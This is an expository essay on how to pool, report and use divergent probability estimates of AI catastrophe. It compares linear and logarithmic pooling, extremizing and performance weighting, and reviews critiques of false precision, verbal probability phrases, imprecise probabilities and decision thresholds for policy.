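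Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe a solution based on a 1968 theorem of Howard Raiffa. When evidence appears, people who had thought it likely get more weight. In their example, two equally expert racegoers learn that a horse won yesterday, and the one who had expected it to win should now get more weight. In the five-person case, the same adjustment raises the weight of the person who said 50% from 20% to 52%, and the pooled estimate is 58% whether the estimates are pooled before or after updating on the evidence.

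The geometric mean of odds, also known as the logarithmic pool, needs no such adjustment. The warning sign multiplies everybody's odds by ten, so it also multiplies the pooled odds by ten, and the result is 9.3% whether people update before or after pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend this rule for people who share the same information but interpret it differently. They point out that if the order mattered, someone could influence a group's opinion by choosing when to release news. They also argue that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a good use of evidence. That seems too harsh if the reader adjusts the weights as Raiffa's theorem requires.

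The drawback of the logarithmic pool is that a near-zero answer can dominate it. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pool zero, whatever the others are. Some superforecasters in the XPT did answer zero, so an analyst using this rule must drop those answers or replace them with a small number. In a group of five with one zero, replacing the zero with 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a million lowers the pool 16-fold, although a forecaster may mean "practically impossible" by either number.

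The median avoids both problems, because neither the lowest nor the highest answer can move it much. But it discards information, since the median would still be 1% even if the two most worried people both said 99%.

Extremizing is appropriate when people have separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give 90% to the same event, each because of private evidence that the others have not seen. The panel as a whole has more evidence than any member, so its estimate should be above 90%. If everybody started from the same odds s, and their evidence is entirely separate, the pooled odds are

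s × (o₁/s) × (o₂/s) × … × (oₙ/s)

where o₁ to oₙ are their present odds. Each ratio is the strength of one person's evidence. Three experts who started at 50% and now say 90% have combined odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

When this formula is applied to the five estimates of AI catastrophe, the result depends enormously on where people started.

| Shared starting point | Pooled estimate if all the evidence is separate |
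|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8.9 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Someone whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 50% must have seen strong evidence of danger, while someone whose estimate fell from 50% to 1% must have seen strong evidence of safety. Ordinary extremizing pushes the combined estimate away from 50%, so it makes sense only if people started near 50%. An extremizing factor of 1 leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged, and with five people, a factor of 5 corresponds to the first row of the table.

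Neither condition holds for AI catastrophe. People who estimate the risk have mostly read the same arguments, seen the same test results and heard each other's numbers. Extremizing their pooled estimate to 0.001% would therefore count the same reasons for doubt several times. Hardly anyone, moreover, starts by assuming that human extinction is as likely as not.

### Properties that no rule can combine

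Four properties seem reasonable to ask of any pooling rule:

- If everyone holds the same opinions, the pool should match them.
- The pooled probability of an event should depend only on people's probabilities for that event.
- No single person should determine the result every time.
- Updating on shared evidence should give the same result before and after pooling.

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early work on such requirements. No rule has all four properties when a question has three or more possible outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that only linear pools with fixed weights have the first two properties, and that these pools have the fourth only if one person gets all the weight, which violates the third.

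For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool does have all four. But the probability it gives to "yes" can change when somebody divides "yes" into parts. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One gives 9% to extinction and 1% to a catastrophe with survivors, and the other gives 1% and 9%. The geometric mean is 3% for each kind of catastrophe and 90% for no catastrophe. Dividing by their total of 96% gives a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, although both people said 10%. A linear pool gives 5% to each kind, and so 10% overall.

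Asking survey respondents separately about extinction and lesser disasters can therefore produce a different logarithmic pool from asking them only about disasters in general. Anyone who uses logarithmic pooling has to choose the list of outcomes first and report it.

How much the conflict matters depends on what the pooled number is for. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an objection from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a pool is nobody's actual belief and so need not behave like one person's beliefs. That is a good answer if the number only summarises a survey, but it is less convincing if a government intends to act on the number and revise it as evidence arrives.

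In principle, a decision-maker could avoid these rules by treating each expert's answer as evidence, like a reading from an instrument. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, call this the supra-Bayesian approach. The decision-maker would need to know how likely each expert is to answer 1% if a catastrophe is coming, how likely they are to give the same answer if it is not, and how correlated the experts' errors are. A weather service can estimate this from thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has such a record for extinction. Koliander and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every purpose.

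### Evidence from ordinary questions

The best evidence for extremizing comes from questions about world politics. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derived a rule with a single adjustable factor and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts, and the extremized forecasts did well. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that the best-fitting factors ranged from 1.161 to 3.921.

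The choice of factor within that range matters much more when the forecast probability is small. Factors in the range turn a pooled forecast of 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. For the five estimates of AI catastrophe, they produce anything from 0.5% to 1 in 63 million. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* lists the freedom to choose the factor among its reasons for scepticism.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains the success of extremizing in two ways: forecasters have different information, and the probability scale ends at 0% and 100%. If the right answer is 1%, a careless forecaster can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by dozens, so random mistakes push the average towards 50%. This bias does not affect the median, and arguably does not affect the geometric mean of odds either. The case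 for extremizing the geometric mean therefore depends mainly on forecasters having different information, which is the weak explanation for AI risk.

Medians have done well too. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the XPT's resolved questions, taking the median improved accuracy over individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change.

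Another approach is to give more weight to people who have proved more accurate. In the best-known version, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. They give a range for each quantity, and the analyst scores them on whether their ranges contain the true values as often as they should and on how narrow the ranges are. The scores become weights in a linear pool, and badly calibrated experts can get a weight of zero. Volcanologists on Montserrat and researchers estimating the harm from contaminated food have used structured methods of this kind.

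Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen, objected that early comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which would make any method look better than it is. The fair test is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights using some seed questions and score the pooled estimates on the rest. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* cites several later validation studies, including a cross-validation that Abigail Colson and Cooke published in 2017. Cooke and his colleagues maintain that performance weights usually beat equal weights in such tests.

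For AI catastrophe, suitable seed questions are hard to find. Experts could forecast benchmark scores or company revenue, but in the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Weights based on such accuracy would probably change the average very little. A high estimate can also dominate the linear pool even when it has a low weight. If the people who said 10% and 50% each had a weight of only 5%, and the other three had 30% each, the pool would fall from 12.2% to 3.3%, but three-quarters of that 3.3% would still come from the person who said 50%.

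None of these results shows which rule is best for very small probabilities. IARPA's tournaments, the main source of data on pooled political forecasts, used events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, and in that range the rules often agree. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean of odds gives 49%, so one outcome would hardly favour either rule.

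Questions with disagreements as wide as those about AI would be a much better test. If the right figure for such questions was 1%, it would take about 32 independent questions, on average, for the results to favour 1% over 12.2% by 20 to 1. If the right figure was 0.001%, it would take about 300 to favour it over 1% by the same margin. Researchers could collect that many questions about unlikely events that resolve within a year, but they would still have to assume that a rule for combining estimates of bank failures or freak storms also works for extinction.

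### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The headline result of "Dissolving AI Risk", an essay entered in a 2022 contest on the future of AI, depended on the rule used to combine estimates. The essay asked 42 readers of online forums for the probability of each of the six steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, but the essay's best estimate was 1.6%.

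The author argued that people underestimate the effect of multiplying uncertain numbers. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't make up for it because a probability cannot exceed 100%. To measure this effect, the author randomly picked one respondent's answer for each of the six questions, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%.

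A smaller case shows why. Suppose that a disaster requires three steps, and that each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with an even chance of each. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Chance of disaster in each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

Half of the combinations have a risk below 1%, so there is an even chance that the world is fairly safe. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the same as using 50% for every step. Independent uncertainty about the steps spreads out the possible risks without lowering their average.

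Anyone who wants the expected loss needs that average. Imagine 800 houses, 100 for each combination, with the disaster being a fire. About 73 houses would burn in the most dangerous group, 24 in the next three, and 3 in the remaining four, which makes 100 fires, or 12.5% of the houses. An insurer who set premiums by the geometric mean would expect only 26 fires and would go bankrupt. In general, if model i has a probability wᵢ of being right and gives a risk of pᵢ, and the disaster would cost L, then

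expected loss = L × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

The sum in brackets is a linear pool. One person deciding about one planet has to do the same calculation as the insurer, even though only one combination is true for that planet.

Some commenters on the essay made this objection, and others questioned the random mixing of answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1 in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, an average of 47%. If the answer for each step is instead drawn at random from either person, the average falls to 2.6%, because most mixtures include several of the optimist's low numbers. Mixing makes sense only if a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. But people who expect AI to be easy to control may also expect companies to use it carefully.

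The author's replies to these comments make it possible to separate the two choices.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Some answers were missing, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but the choice of mean changed the result by a factor of six to eight, and the mixing changed it by a factor of less than two. For a reader who thinks one respondent is right but has no idea which, the relevant figure is about 17%.

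The author defended the geometric mean but cared more about the spread of possible risks than about any average, and recommended finding out whether the world is safe or dangerous. This is sensible advice because the best policy may differ between the two. But a survey that collects a single estimate from each person cannot show how likely a safe world is. Someone might answer 50% because they think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss, or because they think the risk is either 1% or 99% and do not know which.

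The arithmetic mean also has a weakness, because equal weights are hard to justify. Treating all respondents as equally likely to be right favours people with extreme views, and readers of these forums are not a random sample of informed people. In the five-person example, even if everyone else says almost zero, the mean stays above 2% unless the person who said 50% has a weight of less than about 4%. Someone who thinks 12.2% is too high should therefore explain why the more worried people are unlikely to be right, instead of assuming it implicitly by switching to a geometric mean.

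### Reporting a pooled estimate

Before pooling estimates, an analyst has to make sure that people are answering the same question. Averaging Hubinger's ten-year estimate with Williams's three-year estimate would not give the probability of any particular event. If people had different dates or conditions in mind, asking them again is safer than adjusting their answers.

It also helps to publish every answer, or at least the quartiles, the extremes and the number of answers that were zero. Five people who all say 1% have the same median as the five in the example, and almost the same logarithmic pool, but their arithmetic mean is 1% instead of 12.2%. A reader who sees only the median cannot tell whether everyone said 1% or one person said 50%.

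Reporting several pooled estimates shows how much the result depends on the pooling rule. For the five people, a report might give a median of 1%, a logarithmic pool of 1.0% and an arithmetic mean of 12.2%, and explain that the mean should be used for expected losses if each person is equally likely to be right. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is a partial example, with a median and average that differ more than threefold. Analysts should choose their main rule before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the result they prefer.

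No rule for combining estimates protects against copied opinions. Suppose four more people join the original five, and all say 50% because they trust the person who said it first. The arithmetic mean rises from 12.2% to 29%, the logarithmic pool from 1.0% to 7.3%, and the median from 1% to 50%, although nobody has added new evidence. The sensible remedy is to count the five identical answers as one.

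Partial copying is harder to correct. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model that allows for it. In the simplest case, if the errors of n equally good forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are worth about two. Nobody knows the correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe, but surveys could ask respondents which arguments and published figures they relied on. Analysts could then group the answers by origin before pooling them.

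## The charge of false precision

A pooled estimate can look more exact than the evidence behind it. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median of AIRO's four language models for an AI catastrophe by that year was 12.3%. The decimals correctly report what people and models answered, but they are hard to take seriously as estimates of the risk, because nobody can tell a 12.3% chance of catastrophe from a 12.4% one, and a change of wording moved the public's median by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

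False precision means stating a number more finely than the evidence allows. titotal gives a deliberate example, based on a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The researchers found that attacks become less frequent in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If the trend curved downwards very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

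A number can also be badly wrong without being too precise. In another of titotal's examples, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He says 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his round number is some 700 times too high. The answer "a small chance" would have been impossible to prove wrong, but also not very informative. People who want to avoid false precision often end up with this kind of vagueness.

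Some critics of numerical estimates object mainly to the authority that numbers carry. After Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most people would take this for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. "Over 10%" is hardly precise, and rounding it would not satisfy Gold. Gold accepts that people may use probabilities to compare and update their own beliefs, but thinks public warnings can do without them. Saying that the figure is a personal judgement would address much of the complaint.

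### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest version of the charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies, but they argue that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain it. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

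Induction requires a reference class. Car insurers have a good one, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they count. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

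Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and defenders of forecasting build on this point. Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015 would have been unprecedented but would still have belonged to wider classes of events, such as failed negotiations. Forecasts of unusual events can also be informative. On Metaculus, the pooled probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. However, countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the classes proposed for AI are much weaker. Those classes can at most inform a judgement.

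Deduction requires a theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some models are built on the assumption that a machine as capable as a person needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control. Joe Carlsmith's six steps are only a partial answer. They let a critic find the doubtful claim, but each step is still a judgement.

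Governments rarely have such a theory for dangers that depend on human choices. In 2022 American officials considered how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons when deciding which weapons to send Ukraine, and no theory could have given them that probability. As titotal notes, even the asteroid estimate is incomplete, because physics can't predict whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid. If governments had to wait for a deductive model before making policy, they would have to ignore nuclear war as well.

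That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

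A forecaster with an excellent record might still ask to be trusted without giving reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to extinction, and the XPT's results so far give no reason to think it does. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a tendency to exaggerate tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable" from a forecaster's record. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

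This is too strong. In their example, F and G forecast different events, so nearly all of the gap between their scores is luck. If both forecast the same events, luck affects them equally wherever they agree, and about 100,000 questions are enough with the logarithmic score. Only 1% of those questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need only about 1,000. Larger exaggerations take even fewer questions to catch. If G gives 1% to events whose true chance is 1 in a million, about 300 independent questions are normally enough to reject G's 1%, by the rule of three. Researchers could collect that many questions about rare events, but not about events that resemble extinction, so the objection depends on whether skill at forecasting the former carries over to the latter.

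Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push people towards high answers, because the logarithmic score penalises a mistaken zero so heavily. But, as they acknowledge, people can expect their best score under a proper rule if they state the average of the values they think possible. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 1% and 10% are equally likely should answer about 3.7%. That is well above the middle value, but it is the right figure for calculating expected losses.

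### Dismissal needs a probability too

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". A reader of the essay asked whether the policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions would increase the risk, but if nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can be confident of that, or that restrictions are unnecessary.

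Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number in their essay's aside about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They therefore examine reasons forecasts may be too high and deliberately leave out reasons they may be too low. This burden of proof is a reasonable principle for making laws, but it only gives a government a default for when it is unsure. It also treats restrictions as the only thing people might reasonably reject, when they might equally object to a company exposing them to a risk of death.

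The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct for a world of some eight billion people, but the 0.1% is hypothetical. A reduction of 0.0001% would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, and no evidence favors one figure over the other.

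Gowers also makes a point that doesn't depend on a probability estimate. He describes the debate as layers, with the objections that first occur to people at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and then the answers to those replies. In January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone, and he now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. People who disagree about the percentage can still check whether someone's reasons for doubt or alarm hold up against the standard replies.

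Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He retells the story of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 5% would still not know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for a gradual loss of control.

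Harford also worries that talk of P(doom) distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The worry is fair, but anyone who thinks AI gets too much attention compared with nuclear war has already roughly compared the two risks. Putting numbers on the risks makes that comparison easier to see and dispute.

### How people read words

The words that critics often recommend in place of numbers mean very different things to different people. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. Their written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker et al., *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). The officer who wrote that phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he approved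 the Bay of Pigs invasion.

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce it, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later test, 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to similar phrases. They mostly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about others, including "unlikely".

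Official definitions can reduce the confusion. American intelligence guidelines now define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "remote" as 1% to 5%. But this scale can't express most of the disagreement about AI. Its lowest category would have to be extended to cover the AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and every estimate down to 1 in 100 billion.

People misread numbers too, as the reaction to Khan's 15% suggests. But a listener who hears "15%" at least knows what estimate the speaker gave and can ask what it was based on.

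### What rounding costs

The textbook writer Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues tested whether such distinctions carry information, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project on 380 questions about world politics. They divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

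| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official US phrases | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Three categories, like "high confidence" | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Two categories, like "we judge that" | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

The figures are median increases in the Brier score. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most, so vague language loses information from the best forecasters. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the loss, because the superforecasters' median score was only 0.032 before rounding, and 10% of that is 0.003. The official phrases reduced accuracy surprisingly little, probably because their categories are narrower near 0 and 100%, where superforecasters' distinctions improve accuracy most.

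The results for low probabilities matter most for catastrophes. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes Friedman as saying that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. The published results support this only for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' median Brier score got 32% worse. The median score of forecasters as a whole got 0.5% better, and 7.5% better under the logarithmic scoring rule. Rounding helped because many ordinary forecasters had been overconfident, giving probabilities too close to zero.

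The ability to make fine distinctions did not depend much on education or mathematical skill. It was correlated with accuracy, practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability. That is encouraging for intelligence agencies, but people forecasting extinction cannot get the feedback these participants had. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, so participants could see where they had gone wrong and adjust.

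The study is also too coarse to test very small probabilities. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to replace forecasts of 0% with 1%, and three-quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of 5%. By a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide, so 0.38% and 3% would fall in the same category. The study is strong evidence that numbers add information to words in forecasts of world politics, but it gives very little support for the 3 in 0.38% and none for the 8.

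### A range instead of a number

Many philosophers think that weak evidence calls for an imprecise probability, meaning a range or set of probabilities instead of a single one. Elga (2010) illustrates this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* before arguing against it. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any single probability that the next item will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so it seems more honest to give a range such as 10% to 80%.

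Elga objects that no good rule tells a person with such a range how to act. Let H be the statement that the next object is toothpaste, and suppose that someone offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If p is the probability of H, the expected gains in dollars are

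Bet A: 15 − 25p
Bet B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and Bet B if p is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a precise estimate never refuses both bets. For someone with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 on Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 on Bet B. If such bets are treated as optional, this person may turn down both, giving up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

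A stricter rule, betting according to the midpoint of the range (45%), can prevent this, since the person would then take both bets. But they would also have to value a ticket paying $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45, when they used a range because the evidence doesn't support such an exact figure.

Defenders of ranges have a good reply based on one well-known rule, under which people judge each option by its worst expected result across the whole range. Someone who follows this rule and looks ahead will see that taking Bet A leads to taking Bet B as well, for a sure $5, while refusing Bet A leads to nothing. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* concedes that this rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) also argues against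 Elga that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Ranges are therefore not irrational in themselves, provided that people plan ahead instead of taking each choice alone.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. For the die with three unseen faces, the visible faces are one star and two blanks, so the belief in a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance, and it shrinks as more faces are seen.

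Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three parts that add up to 1: the evidence for catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). A single probability depends only on the first two:

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can therefore both say 25% and mean very different things.

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
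| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The ignorant expert's 25% is fragile. If a small piece of evidence raised C from 0.001 to 0.002, the probability would jump to 40%. The same change would hardly affect the other expert's estimate. Lohn is right that policymakers would want to know which kind of 25% they have been given.

His scheme could also explain some disagreements. Suppose sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and worried people put it at 25%. Both groups could assign 0.0005 to the evidence for catastrophe and still reach those figures if the sceptics assigned about 0.5 to the evidence against it and the worried group assigned 0.0015. Their disagreement would then be about how good the reasons for reassurance are.

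### Do two numbers solve the problem?

A range avoids a falsely precise single number, but somebody has to choose its ends. If the evidence about the stranger's bag can't justify 45%, it can't justify 10% and 80% over 9% and 83% either. Some philosophers answer that the ends should themselves be vague, but a person who has to act must still decide where the range stops. The ends can matter as much as a single estimate would. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% to 20%, and judges each policy by its worst expected result, will pay for protection as if the risk were 20%. If the top of the range were 40%, they would pay up to twice as much, and they have no data to determine which figure is right.

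A probability range so wide that nobody can object to it is useless. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not moves a range of 0.1% to 20% up to about 1% to 71%. The same evidence leaves a range of 0% to 100% unchanged, and no other evidence would narrow it for a person who starts there.

Belief and plausibility have the same difficulty. Lohn calls both "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and his examples show how much the results depend on how an analyst fills in the missing parts. In these examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. Dempster's rule, which distributes the conflict proportionally,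 gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

A probability estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe can't be checked against the outcome in the way a range for a quantity can. When epidemiologists gave ranges for COVID-19 deaths, many turned out to be too narrow. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and either result is consistent with any probability from 0.1% to 20%.

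A simpler way to show how firm an estimate is would be to ask forecasters what would change it. Suppose two people both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. One says they would raise their estimate to 10% if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a national power grid for a day, and the other says they would raise theirs to 1.1%. Neither has to invent a range, and if such an attack happens, anyone can check whether they changed their estimates as they said they would.

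## When a probability changes a decision

An estimate can be useful without being precise. It has decision value if at least one possible result would change someone's choice. A weather forecast has decision value for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for someone who always carries one.

### A threshold for action

Suppose that a government can pay $1 billion for a measure that halves the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance without the measure is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × p × $10 trillion. That is more than the price if

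p > $1 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 1 in 5,000

The measure prevents an expected loss of $50 billion if the risk is 1%, and $500 billion if it is 10%. The government should pay for it in either case, so it gains nothing by finding out which figure is right. If the risk is 1 in a million, the measure prevents an expected loss of only $5 million, and the government should not pay for it.

The threshold depends on the measure as well as the danger. If a measure with the same effect cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 4%, so the measure would be worth taking if the probability were 10% but not if it were 1%.

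Doubts about whether the measure works raise the threshold. If it has a one in ten chance of halving the risk and otherwise does nothing, the average reduction is 5% and the threshold rises to 1 in 500.

A measure can also create risks. For example, a law that slows careful AI developers might put careless ones in the lead. If the measure adds a chance q of an equally large catastrophe, it is worth buying only if 0.5p − q is more than 1 in 10,000.

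| Risk added by the measure | Threshold for the original risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.02% |

In the last row, the government again needs to know whether the original risk is 1% or 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are even partly right that restrictions on AI would increase the danger, the side effects could matter far more than the price.

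### What a better estimate is worth

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Suppose the government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million. The average is about 0.5%, so the government should buy the $1 billion measure. A study that revealed the true risk would have an even chance of preventing the government from spending $1 billion for almost no benefit, so the study is worth almost $500 million. If the two possibilities were 1% and 10%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government should buy the measure either way.

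Information can also be valuable when the danger is probably tiny. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the risk is 1%, and otherwise it is 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 9,900, so the government should not buy the measure yet. But there is a 1 in 100 chance that the study would lead it to buy the measure, for a net benefit of $49 billion, which makes the study worth $490 million. Real studies rarely reveal the true risk, so these figures are upper limits.

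### The station blackout rule

The NRC has used calculated accident rates to make decisions for decades, although the totals have been less reliable than analysts hoped. Since 1995 its policy has been to use PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allow. Siu and colleagues stress that PRA results are "not the sole basis" for the NRC's decisions. Staff also consider factors such as safety margins and whether a plant has several layers of defence.

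Much of this work is ranking. Inspectors use PRA to judge which faults matter most, and more dangerous incidents generally get larger investigation teams. A ranking can be right even if the total is wrong, because the order stays the same if every rate is too low by the same factor. The NRC has also dropped or loosened some requirements for controlling combustible gas, because PRAs showed that these requirements would not help in the accidents that contributed most to the risk.

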